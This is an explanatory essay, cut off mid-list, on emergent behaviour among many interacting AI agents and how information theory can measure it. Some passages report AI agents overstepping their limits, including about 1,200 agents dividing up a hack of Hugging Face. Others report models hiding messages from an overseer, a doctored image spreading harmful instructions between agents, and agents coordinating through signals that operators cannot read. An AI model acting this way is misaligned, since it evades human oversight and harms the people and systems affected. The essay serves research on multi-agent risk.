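# Emergent complexity from many interacting AI systems, and the limits of observing it

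## From single AI systems to populations of them

Emergent complexity in AI is collective behaviour that nobody designed. It arises when many AI systems act at the same time and respond to one another and to the people and institutions around them. Researchers study it using ideas from two older fields. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Complex systems theory, which took shape in the second half of the twentieth century, studies the patterns that form when many components interact in physics, biology, economies and societies. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Large and Complex Systems of Agents* recommends game theory when a few parties have a lot at stake in each encounter, and complex systems theory when there are very large numbers of encounters that may each matter little.

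Most work on AI safety considers one system at a time, with developers training, testing and releasing each model individually. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report by more than forty researchers, argues that systems that work as intended on their own can still cause harm together, and that tests of single systems will miss this harm.

### What an AI agent is

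An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can act along the way, for example by trading, sending messages or running code. Researchers do not agree on exactly which systems count as agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of thirty widely used agents, sets four conditions. The system must do most of its work without continuous input from a user. It must break a broad goal into smaller ones, which in practice meant using outside software at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change something outside the conversation, so it needs permission to write to a computer as well as read from it. And it must cope with vague instructions across a range of tasks.

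This definition of an agent excludes chatbots that only answer questions, because they change nothing outside the conversation, and pricing algorithms, because they do one narrow job. Excluding pricing algorithms suits a catalogue of general-purpose products but not the study of interaction, because much of the evidence about how AI systems affect one another comes from narrow programs that set prices or trade shares. The looser definition, any AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can act, includes these programs.

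OpenAI's Dots are a current example of general-purpose agents. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes a personal agent with its own cloud computer and browser, connections to more than 4,000 apps, and the ability to keep working after the user closes the chat. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, a Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through any accounts its user lets it access.

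### What changes when there are many

A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Its micro level is the behaviour of the individual agents, and its macro level is the behaviour of the system as a whole. Hammond and colleagues give a low-stakes example in which an AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, lets its user choose later and cancels the rest. The assistant has served its user well, so nothing has gone wrong at the micro level. But if ten thousand assistants do the same, the restaurants are fully booked but half empty. No user asked for this macro-level outcome, and nobody could discover it from any one assistant's log.

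Once the restaurants react, they create feedback, a loop in which a system's output changes its own later input, often through the reactions of others. Feedback can amplify a disturbance or dampen it. If the restaurants start charging deposits, blanket booking becomes expensive and the problem shrinks. If they overbook to make up for the no-shows, some diners arrive to find no table, assistants book even more widely to guard against this, and the problem grows.

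A town like this is complex in the technical sense: it has many parts that interact and adapt to one another, and effects can be out of proportion to causes. Size alone does not make a system complex. A million pocket calculators on separate desks form a large but simple system, because anyone who knows what each calculator does can add up what they all do.

Adaptation is probably the main reason that a population of AI systems may not behave as a single one would. In Q-learning, a standard method, a program learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation. Under modest conditions, a single learner is guaranteed to settle on the best policy. But several learners with partly conflicting interests can cycle without settling, even though they use the same rule, because each one's environment now includes other learners whose behaviour keeps changing.

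In a non-linear system, effects can be out of proportion to their causes, so a small change in the system's state can send it down a very different path. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Fort, who placed two OpenAI models in a loop, GPT-4V, which interprets images, and DALL-E 3, which draws them. The loop was stable or unstable depending on the initial input. Theorists have also shown that in some models of learning agents, chaos, meaning extreme sensitivity to starting conditions, becomes the norm as the number of agents rises. These results concern small abstract games with simple learners, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems when they wrote.

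### The population in late 2026

The number of people with access to such systems rose quickly during 2026. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February and more than 1.2 billion by early December, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Not everyone who uses ChatGPT runs an agent, so the number of paying users better indicates how many people could use a Dot. When OpenAI launched Dots in September, individual subscribers needed a $100-a-month plan. Forlini reported that on 2 December the company opened them to its $20 plan and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

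Meta released its own personal agent, Muse, on 8 September (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The number of accounts overstates how many people use Muse regularly. A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Zuckerberg said about a quarter of those who had set up the agent used it daily (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*). That is still about 2.5 million people using one company's agent on a given day, in two countries, six weeks after launch.

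A small number of companies make most of these agents and the models they run on. Of the thirty agents in the Index, US companies make 21 and Chinese companies five, and nearly all thirty run on one of three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Staufer and colleagues closed their list at the end of 2025, before Muse and Dots existed, and they chose prominent agents, so a survey of small or home-made ones might show more variety. But because so many agents share a few models, the parts of the system are not independent of one another. In November OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks to models cheaper to run than its most powerful one. A decision like that by one company can change the behavior of many agents at once.

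### One owner or many

Hammond and colleagues use "principal" for the party on whose behalf an agent acts, and the number of principals matters a good deal.

Sometimes a single company controls all the agents. It may deploy a team of them on one job because parts of the work must happen in different places at the same time, because the whole job is too complicated for one agent, or because it wants the others to carry on if one fails. The company sets the goal, chooses the models and can, at least in principle, read every log and stop the work. It can also give every agent exactly the same objective, which is rarely possible with people. For example, two players on a football team both want to win, but each may also want to be the one who scores.

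Agents with different owners have no such common designer. They meet on a shopping site, in an inbox or on a road, each with its own instructions, and nobody has planned the encounter or has authority over all sides of it. Staufer and colleagues point out that agents working through a web browser operate on sites whose owners may have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms with it. At the end of 2025, only six of the thirty agents, all business products, supported the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a common standard for messages between agents. Twenty supported the Model Context Protocol, which connects an agent to tools. Most contact between agents with different owners was therefore probably indirect. For example, one agent finds the table already taken or the price already changed, but cannot tell that another agent was the cause.

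The two situations overlap, since a company's team of agents may also deal with outsiders. They differ most in who could fix a problem. A team's owner can change its design, but for agents without a common owner, the only remedy is the rules of the place where they interact.

### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by asking whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agree.

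*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objective, and *conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose objectives only partly overlap. Conflict here includes any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another (in economists' terms, any outcome off the Pareto frontier), such as wars and the empty restaurants. *Collusion* is cooperation where people wanted competition, as between rival sellers. The scheme does not count agents with wholly opposed objectives as failing to cooperate, because one agent's gain is another's loss and they have nothing to cooperate about.

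The researchers ran their own experiment on miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American driving convention, in which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention, in which they pull over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both, and each chose what its car should do. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Each specialist was following a good rule, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the fault. Because the researchers chose rules that clash, the experiment shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they would.

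Motwani and colleagues tested collusion by instructing one language model to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that a second model could decode it without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time. Neither model had special training in hiding messages.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. The other two failures, conflict and collusion, may get worse because they stem from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively.

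Behind the failures the same researchers list seven risk factors, conditions that make failure likelier more or less regardless of the agents' exact aims.

| Risk factor | How it contributes to failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents hold information that others lack, and may gain by concealing or distorting it. |
| Network effects | Errors spread along the links between agents, and a small change in the links can alter the behaviour of the whole group. |
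| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour some traits over others, including unwelcome ones such as deceptiveness. |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another fall into feedback loops, cycles or abrupt shifts. |
| Commitment and trust | Agents that cannot make believable promises miss the gains from cooperation; agents that can make them can also make believable threats. |
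| Emergent agency | A group has goals or capabilities that none of its members has. |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers gain new openings, such as a malicious instruction that one agent passes on to the next. |

The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues do not present the list as complete. The evidence for them is also uneven, with some of the best supporting network effects. In another of their experiments, GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or as comedy. After each round, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the questions from the latest version. It answered about 96% correctly at first, but less than 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was roughly five points per rewrite, which someone testing a single rewrite might well have considered tolerable. Current models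 would presumably lose less per step, but small losses add up along a chain whichever model is used.

Gu and colleagues found that one doctored image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents during their routine exchanges. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, so making the network a thousand times larger adds only a fixed number of steps.

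Emergent agency is the only one of the taxonomy's seven categories for which the researchers offer no case study, and they say they knew of no example among advanced AI agents. They also say little about the possible benefits of multi-agent systems, such as greater robustness and wider access to AI. The taxonomy is best read as a list of what could go wrong, since it does not estimate how likely any of it is.

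### From rare to ordinary

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that groups of advanced agents were still rare and that many existing ones were tightly controlled, like the robots in an automated warehouse. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report, acknowledged in its announcement, *New Report*, that most of the dynamics the report discussed had not yet emerged.

Less than two years later, AI agents are no longer rare. Millions of people have personal agents that shop and write on their behalf. Agents also work in much larger groups than before, sometimes outside their instructions. *Why 'AI swarms' have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents divided up the work of hacking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Knowledge of how strongly these agents affect one another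 has not grown as fast. The published figures count users and accounts, but they don't measure what passes between agents, which is what complexity depends on.

Three claims about this new population are in dispute, and a person can accept one without the others.

- Widespread use of AI changes aggregate behaviour, so that markets, institutions and armed forces act differently as wholes, and not only in the individual tasks that people hand over.
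- No single observer can see the whole, whether because the records lie scattered among companies and governments or for some deeper reason that better access would not remove.
- The resulting complexity can be measured and governed well enough to prevent serious harm. Some researchers think it can, with the right indicators and automatic limits, and others doubt it.

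## What it means for behaviour to be emergent

All three disputes depend on the meaning of "emergent", which scientists and philosophers use in two senses. Claims about AI need only the modest sense, in which the behaviour of a whole is emergent if it follows from how its parts interact but is hard to work out from them. In the bold sense, nobody could work out the behaviour from the parts, even with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power.

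### Why knowing the parts is not enough

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) gave one of the best-known defences of the modest sense. He accepted reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same few basic laws, but rejected what he called its "constructionist" converse, that someone who knows those laws can reconstruct the rest of the world from them. Large collections of particles have properties that physicists cannot find by extrapolating from a few particles.

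One of Anderson's examples concerns handedness. The laws that govern ordinary matter treat left and right alike. An ammonia molecule is a small pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip, and the nitrogen slips through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Over time the molecule favours neither orientation, as the laws would suggest. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip more slowly. Purely because of its size, a sugar molecule, with about forty atoms, never flips, so it keeps a handedness that the laws do not single out. Anderson also pointed out that physicists had every basic law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, thirty years before they did so.

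Herbert Simon reached a similar position by studying organisations. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a "nonsimple way", so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot trivially infer the properties of the whole. A person can therefore be a reductionist in principle and a holist in practice. Simon still favoured this "weak" reading of emergence in a 1996 text quoted in *Simon on complexity* (2013).

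Simon also explained why people can often understand complex systems anyway. His example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within each room have evened out but the rooms still differ, and after a few days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Once each room has settled, an engineer needs only one thermometer per room to follow the building. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate.

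He found the same pattern in most social systems, where people deal mainly with a few colleagues and superiors. One reason is that a person can hold only one conversation at a time, a limit software agents don't have. If agents link previously separate markets or organisations closely enough, a few aggregate measurements may no longer be enough to track the whole system.

### Weak and strong emergence

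The philosopher Mark Bedau turned the modest sense into a definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He considers a system of small parts and a rule, called the microdynamic, that determines how the parts change from one moment to the next. The system's external conditions are its starting state, whatever enters from outside, and any random events. A macrostate is a property of the whole that consists entirely of the states of the parts. It is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step.

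Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three of them are. These rules are the entire microdynamic, yet as far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out what becomes of the R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, was to run it. It throws off debris and small moving shapes called gliders, and settles down after 1,103 steps. Conway also proved that patterns in the game can act as a universal computer, so no procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle. Later writers call this lack of shortcuts computational irreducibility.

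Behaviour that can only be found by simulation can still be studied statistically. For example, a researcher can start the Game of Life from thousands of random grids, count how many soon produce a glider, and state the result as a probability. Bedau regards such regularities as macro-level laws, even though nobody can derive them from Conway's rule alone.

Strong emergence, in the version that the philosopher Timothy O'Connor defended and Bedau criticises, means that a property of the whole acts on the parts with a power that does not come from the parts or their arrangement. Bedau grants that this is logically possible but finds it "uncomfortably like magic". He also found no active research programme behind it. Its defenders kept citing the same few papers on embryonic cells and consciousness, most of them about twenty-five years old by then.

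*Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (2022) puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls a phenomenon weakly emergent. They should produce a model that leads from the parts to the whole, and the harder such a model is to build, the more likely it is that the phenomenon is strongly emergent. Anderson's example of superconductivity counts against this inference. Physicists failed to explain superconductivity for thirty years before they succeeded, and during that time their failure looked the same as it would have if no explanation were possible.

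The question hardly arises for AI, because a language model is a program whose output follows from its weights, its input and some random draws. Anyone with copies of all the agents in an episode, and a record of everything that reached them, could in principle rerun the episode and get the same result. That record would include people's reactions, which count as external conditions. Weak emergence is also enough to explain why tests of single agents miss harm that the agents cause together. In an open system such as a market, even a perfect simulation could predict the future only if it were given in advance all the news, orders and accidents that will enter the system.

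AI researchers usually apply a somewhat wider test than Bedau's. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) count behaviour as emergent if it arises through the interaction of a system's components and nobody can deduce it from any one component alone. This test includes cases simple enough to solve on paper. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, someone could have foreseen the blocked road without a simulation, but only by knowing both conventions.

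### Emergence and surprise

Calling behaviour emergent means more than saying that nobody expected it. Otherwise, a stock-market bubble would stop being emergent once economists understood bubbles. Some of the literature can suggest the narrower meaning. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* describes weakly emergent phenomena as ones that may surprise an observer at first but are easy to explain afterwards. In *Types and Forms of Emergence*, the computer scientist Jochen Fromm writes of an effect whose cause is not immediately visible.

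Under Bedau's definition, whether behaviour is emergent depends on whether a derivation without simulation exists, regardless of whether anyone has found one. Even a calculator of superhuman speed would have to run the R pentomino step by step. Gliders are still emergent, even though they no longer surprise people who know the Game of Life.

Philosophers have not settled whether weak emergence is a fact about the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* defends a reading on which it is, but also reports Wilson's objection that a test of what can be derived is still a test of knowledge and not of the world.

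The sceptic has a point in practice, because proofs that no shortcut exists are rare. Bedau had no such proof for the R pentomino and relied on the evidence that nobody had found a shortcut. A claim of weak emergence in his strict sense is therefore provisional. The wider test is more secure because it compares what the parts do separately with what they do together, and an investigator can record both.

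### Emergence or mere addition

The behaviour of a whole is not emergent if an investigator can reproduce it by summing, averaging or choosing among the separate results of its parts. Fromm gives the example of the average salary of people with doctorates, which is not emergent because each of them has a salary. The slope of a sand pile is emergent, at least in a minimal sense, because a grain of sand has no slope.

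A traffic jam can form on a busy road without a crash or roadworks. One driver brakes slightly, the driver behind reacts a moment late and brakes harder, and so on until someone further back stops. An investigator who recorded each driver alone on the same road and combined the records would predict free-flowing traffic, so the jam is emergent. The jam also drifts backwards along the road while the cars in it move forwards. It is less clear whether the jam is emergent on Bedau's strict definition, because mathematicians can work out from equations when dense traffic becomes unstable, although predicting a particular jam generally takes a simulation.

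Suppose ten thousand copies of one model read the same headline, and each sells a hundred shares, as it would have done alone. Together they sell a million shares. However sharply the price falls, this sale is not emergent, because it is just the sum of the individual sales. A tester could have predicted its size by testing one copy and multiplying by the number of copies. It is a case of what researchers call algorithmic monoculture, the reliance of many users on the same or very similar models. If the copies also watch the price, the first wave of selling lowers the price, which triggers a second wave. That second wave is emergent, because no copy would have sold again without the others.

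A team can outscore its best member without any emergent behaviour. Suppose one agent answers questions 1 to 60 of a hundred-question test correctly, another answers questions 41 to 90 correctly, and a checker picks the right answer whenever either agent has it. The team scores 90, while its members score 60 and 50. But anyone could work out the 90 from the two answer sheets alone, so the gain comes from selection, which is no more emergent than addition. The result would be emergent if the agents discussed a question that both had got wrong and arrived at the right answer. You can't tell the two cases apart from a high team score alone, but information theory offers ways to measure the difference.

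Erisken and colleagues, cited by Darius and colleagues, made this kind of comparison with language models. They tested the models alone and in groups, and could not predict the group's behaviour from a linear combination of the individual results.

### Fromm's types

Emergent behaviour ranges from harmless and easy to predict to harmful and hard to predict. Fromm classifies it by the kind of feedback in the system, especially whether the state of the whole affects the parts in turn.

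| Type | Feedback | Predictability, according to Fromm | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, simple | None from the whole to the parts, though parts may set one another off | Predictable | A clock; an avalanche |
| II, weak | From the whole back to the parts, either damping (IIa, stable) or amplifying (IIb, unstable) | Predictable in principle, but not in every detail | A flock of birds (IIa); a fad (IIb) |
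| III, multiple | Many loops, with damping and amplifying feedback together | Chaotic or not predictable | A stock market with bubbles of all sizes |
| IV, strong | Loops between whole systems, with new levels of organisation | Not predictable even in principle | Life; culture |

The traffic jam is closest to type I, since each driver responds to the car in front and not to the jam as a whole. Once navigation apps report the jam and send drivers down side streets, the jam as a whole affects what individual drivers do, and the case becomes type II.

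Darius and colleagues use the types as warning signs. They argue that a system's structure indicates what sort of effect to expect, though not exactly what will happen. Their simplest example is training language models on text from the web. The quality of the web can hold steady if people correct errors in the models' output before it goes into the next round of training (type IIa). If crawlers collect the output uncorrected, each generation of models learns from the mistakes of the last and errors accumulate (type IIb).

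Darius and colleagues leave out type IV because they see no example of it among multi-agent systems. They also leave out type I because they say it concerns fixed machines or passive parts such as water molecules. This seems too quick, since Fromm counts chain reactions as type I, and the doctored image that Gu and colleagues sent through a network of agents spread from one to the next in much the same way. Their account of type II also differs from Fromm's. He says a stable type II system has mainly damping feedback, and he places mixtures of damping and amplifying feedback in type III. Darius and colleagues describe the stable form of type II as a mixture that reaches equilibrium, which blurs the line between types II and III.

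### The smart-grid scenario

The study's main application is a hypothetical future electricity system full of AI agents. Today's grids still rely mainly on human operators in control centres, and Darius and colleagues acknowledge that the agents are an assumption.

They place agents at four levels. In each home, agents run the appliances, solar panels and battery, and buy or sell power. A "virtual power plant" pools many homes and bids on the wholesale market for them. At the national level, agents forecast demand and relieve overloaded lines, and at the international level they trade across borders. Four patterns then develop, each more complex than the last.

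The simplest case is herding. A slightly optimistic forecast for renewable energy leads several trading programs to buy, and the price rises a little. Trend-following programs and people then buy as well. The trade press reports the rising price, which draws in more buyers, until the price no longer reflects the cost of generating power. A power-station failure or profit-taking then brings it down. Darius and colleagues class this as type IIb.

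The next example is tacit collusion, in which rival sellers keep prices high without any agreement. One seller's program raises its price a little. A rival's program, which has learned to maximise profit, also raises its price because it can keep its market share at a higher margin. The first program detects that the increase was profitable and holds the new price or raises it again. The study also assigns this to type IIb, but the label "unstable" fits poorly because the same passage describes the high prices as an equilibrium.

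The third pattern, type III, needs a mixture of agents. Some follow trends, others sell into bubbles and buy in crashes, and a few place small orders to fake the start of a trend and profit from those who follow. Amplifying and damping feedback act together, so bubbles of different sizes keep forming and bursting.

The last pattern is a chain of events that ends in a blackout:

1. Agents with only a partial view of the grid learn to coordinate by exchanging signals that nobody programmed.
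2. The signals are efficient but unintelligible to people, so operators cannot check them or define what normal traffic looks like.
3. The coordination works well in familiar conditions and breaks easily in unfamiliar ones.
4. An attacker learns the code and injects false signals, or a fault has the same effect.
5. Cooperation between the agents collapses, and they no longer keep the grid in balance.
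6. The failure spreads through the power lines and the communication networks that depend on each other, and the lights go out.

Darius and colleagues give evidence for several links in this chain. Zhang and colleagues developed a method that lets agents decide when they need to communicate, which cut their messages by up to 30–40% while keeping voltage at least as stable. A cyberattack in Ukraine in 2015 cut power to about 225,000 households, and in Italy's 2003 blackout a failure spread between the electricity and communication networks. But the research on learned signals comes mostly from simulations, and AI agents played no part in either blackout. There is no evidence yet for the chain as a whole. The scenario is useful for deciding what to monitor, but it gives no reason to think such a blackout is likely.

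### Four ideas that emergence is not

Researchers also call an ability emergent when a large model has it and smaller models of the same kind lack it. Kilian (2024) uses the word this way in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, warning that the most advanced systems show unexpected capabilities that developers have few ways to assess beforehand. A model can have such an ability while working alone, though one could say the ability emerges from the model's artificial neurons. Evidence of sudden new abilities in one model is therefore not evidence about what many models do together.

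*Systemic risk* is the risk that a failure spreads until it impairs a whole system, such as finance or the power grid. The term refers to the extent of the damage, whereas emergence refers to how behaviour arises. Flocking in birds, for example, is emergent but harmless. If one data centre fails and every agent running on it stops, the damage may be systemic even though the agents have not interacted.

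The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term "normal accident" in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems with two features. One is interactive complexity, which means small failures can combine in ways that operators neither expect nor quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, which means there is too little slack or time to stop one failure from causing the next. By "normal" he meant inherent in the system, not frequent. The smart-grid blackout would be a normal accident if it began with a few small faults. Emergence is broader because it doesn't require a fault. In the traffic jam, every car works and every driver behaves sensibly.

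Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea of *structural risk* in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse left something out. The examples in GovAI's summary of the article include AI's possible destabilising effects on nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict. Kilian defines structural risks as dynamics that arise when people develop and use advanced AI within a wider society, including its incentives and imbalances of power. He divides them by what comes first: a social condition that makes AI more dangerous, an AI system that changes social conditions, or a harmful feedback loop between the two.

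Structural risk has no sharp boundary. Kilian notes that some researchers consider most AI risks structural, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a definition based on how much structural causes matter would be vague. Structural risk differs from emergence because it directs attention to the pressures behind a decision, even when the decision concerns only one system. Suppose a company releases a model before it has finished testing because a rival is about to release one. The danger is structural, and a single model is enough to cause the harm. The race between the companies is also emergent, because each one's haste gives the other a reason to hurry.

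## How emergence can be measured

It is often impossible to test for emergence by running the agents separately and then together. A regulator, for example, cannot rerun a past day's market with each trading program alone in it, and has only the records of what the programs did. Researchers have developed ways to look for emergence in such records using information theory, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Other researchers look for signs that a whole system is close to a sudden change, which doesn't require records of the individual agents.

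### Information from two sources

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Suppose a trading agent buys and sells equally often. If an analyst can predict every one of its trades from a second agent's log, the log carries 1 bit about each trade. If the predictions are right nine times in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits, and if they are right half the time, it carries nothing. Correlation mainly detects straight-line relationships, but mutual information detects any kind and is zero only if the two things are independent. It does not show that one causes the other, since two agents that never interact may trade alike because they read the same news.

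When there are two sources of information, we need to know how the information is distributed between them as well as the total. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Neither letter alone reveals anything about the message, but together they reveal all of it. This is synergy, information that is available only from several parts together. If both letters instead contain the message in plain text, the recipient can lose one and still read the message. The letters then carry redundancy, information that each part carries on its own.

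Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition in 2010. It splits the information that two sources give about a target into four parts: what only the first source provides, what only the second provides, what either one provides (redundant information), and what only the two together provide (synergistic information).

If a payment goes through only when two checking agents both approve it, and each agent approves half of all payments at random, then a quarter of payments go through. An outsider therefore has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether a given payment goes through. Learning one agent's decision removes 0.31 bits on average, because a rejection means the payment fails and an approval leaves an even chance that it goes through. Learning both decisions removes all 0.81 bits, which is 0.19 bits more than the sum of the two separate contributions. This surplus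 equals the synergy minus the redundancy.

Mutual information alone gives three equations for four unknown amounts, so the calculation also needs a definition of redundancy or synergy. A common one, the "minimum rule", sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two separate contributions. For the payment, it gives 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, use another definition for the same case. It counts as synergy only the information someone could disclose about the outcome without revealing anything about either agent's own decision, and it gives 0.31 bits of synergy.

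Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 rival approaches and find no consensus on which is best. More research is unlikely to produce an approach that satisfies everybody, because mathematicians have proved that some of the properties people want from a definition are incompatible.

### A practical test

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, found a way around this dispute. Their practical criterion, Psi, uses only ordinary mutual information, so its value is the same whichever definition of redundancy an analyst prefers. The analyst first chooses a macro variable, a quantity that describes the whole, such as a market's average price or the centre of a flock. Psi is the information that this variable carries about its own future, minus the sum of what each part carries about that future:

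Psi = I(whole now; whole later) − [I(part 1 now; whole later) + … + I(part *n* now; whole later)]

Here I stands for mutual information. If Psi is above zero, the whole predicts its own future better than the parts' separate contributions can explain. Rosas and colleagues proved that a positive value is sufficient for emergence in their sense, which concerns prediction and not Bedau's question of whether a shortcut exists.

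In the simplest example, bits change randomly at every step but keep their parity, meaning that the number of 1s stays odd or stays even. Two such bits can represent two agents that each buy or sell at every step. Each agent's record looks like a series of coin tosses, but the two agents either always make the same choice or always make different ones, depending on the first step. The macro variable is whether they agree. Its current value gives 1 bit of information about its next value, enough to predict it perfectly, while either agent's latest trade alone gives none. Psi is therefore 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. If parity carried over to the next step only nine times in ten, Psi would be 0.53.

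Rosas and colleagues also tried the criterion on the Game of Life. They set two of its moving shapes on a collision course in a grid of 225 cells, ran the game for 1,000 steps, and used the types of shape present as the macro variable. The initial types carried 0.99 bits of information about the final types, and Psi was 0.58. The criterion therefore identifies gliders and similar shapes as emergent, as most people who study emergence would want.

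But a positive Psi does not prove that the parts interact. Suppose two agents ignore each other, and each picks "buy" or "sell" at random on the first day and repeats that choice forever. Whether they agree is again a lasting fact that neither agent's record reveals alone, so Psi is again 1. An analyst can tell this pair from the previous one by matching the first agent's record from one run with the second agent's record from another. The agents that repeat their first choice still agree or disagree consistently, so Psi stays at 1. The previous pair, which only looked random, now agree half the time, and Psi falls to 0. A score therefore means little until someone compares it with scores from records in which any real coordination has been destroyed.

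### Why a herd of clones scores below zero

Now suppose ten identical agents all hold the same bit, "buy" or "sell", and never change it. The macro variable is the choice they share. It carries 1 bit about its own future. Each agent carries that same bit, so the formula subtracts it ten times and Psi is 1 − 10 = −9. A negative Psi is therefore inconclusive, because a system can contain synergy and still score below zero if its parts share a lot of information.

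The low score is fair if the clones do not react to one another, because their joint sale is then just the sum of their separate sales. But ten agents that sell because they are copying one another can leave the same records and get the same score. Either herd may do more damage than the pair with the hidden pattern, since all ten sell at once. An alarm based on Psi would therefore miss what may be the more dangerous case. Many agents share a few models, as later evidence on correlated choices shows.

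A different measure, the average degree of redundancy, detects the clones. *Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the sum of the information each part provides about a target, divided by the information all the parts provide together. It indicates how many parts could each supply a typical piece of the information. It is 10 for the ten clones and 0 for the parity pair. Like Psi, it does not depend on the rival definitions, and the number of quantities to estimate grows only in proportion to the number of parts. But one of those quantities is the information from all parts jointly, and estimating it takes a great deal of data when the parts are many and varied.

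*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) corrects Psi by adding back information that it subtracts too many times. The first correction adds back, *n* − 1 times, the information that all *n* parts share. For the clones this gives −9 + 9 = 0, which is better than −9 but still doesn't indicate emergence. Further corrections do the same for information that smaller groups share, but they require increasing amounts of computation.

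They tested the method on ten simulated birds and ten real fish, using the centre of the group as the macro variable. In the most rigid simulated flock, where the birds circle together without trying to avoid one another, the first correction raised Psi from −1.39 to 0.66. The fish were Japanese ayu filmed from above in a shallow tank. They visibly moved as a school, but the original Psi averaged −0.01 across six recordings. The correction raised that average to 0.98.

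The correction requires a definition of redundancy, which brings back the dispute that Psi avoided. Sas and colleagues used the minimum rule, which can find redundancy between unrelated parts. For example, suppose ten agents each hold a lasting, independently chosen bit, and the macro variable is the full list of ten bits. The original Psi is 10 − 10 = 0, which is right. The minimum rule counts 1 bit as shared by all ten, so the corrected Psi is 9, although the agents have never interacted. The ranking of flocks also depends on the degree of correction. The original Psi was highest for a loose flock, but the fully corrected Psi was highest for the rigid one. These estimators make an analyst less likely to overlook emergence in a large group of similar agents, but they make a positive result harder to interpret.

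### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied Psi and related measures to groups of language models playing a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group's numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot communicate, and they do not know the group's size or each other's guesses.

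Agents do worse in this game when they all think alike. If ten agents all follow the usual strategy of guessing the middle of the remaining range, their total is always a multiple of ten, so it can never reach a target of 93 and instead swings between too high and too low. To succeed, the agents have to behave differently from one another, for example with some changing their guesses while others keep theirs.

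Riedl first ran 7,150 games with groups of 3 to 15 agents. Each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. The main experiment used groups of ten, which seemed to be the hardest setting, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. There were 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- In the *plain* condition, the agents received only the rules and advice to guess the middle of the range.
- In the *persona* condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who loves classical music.
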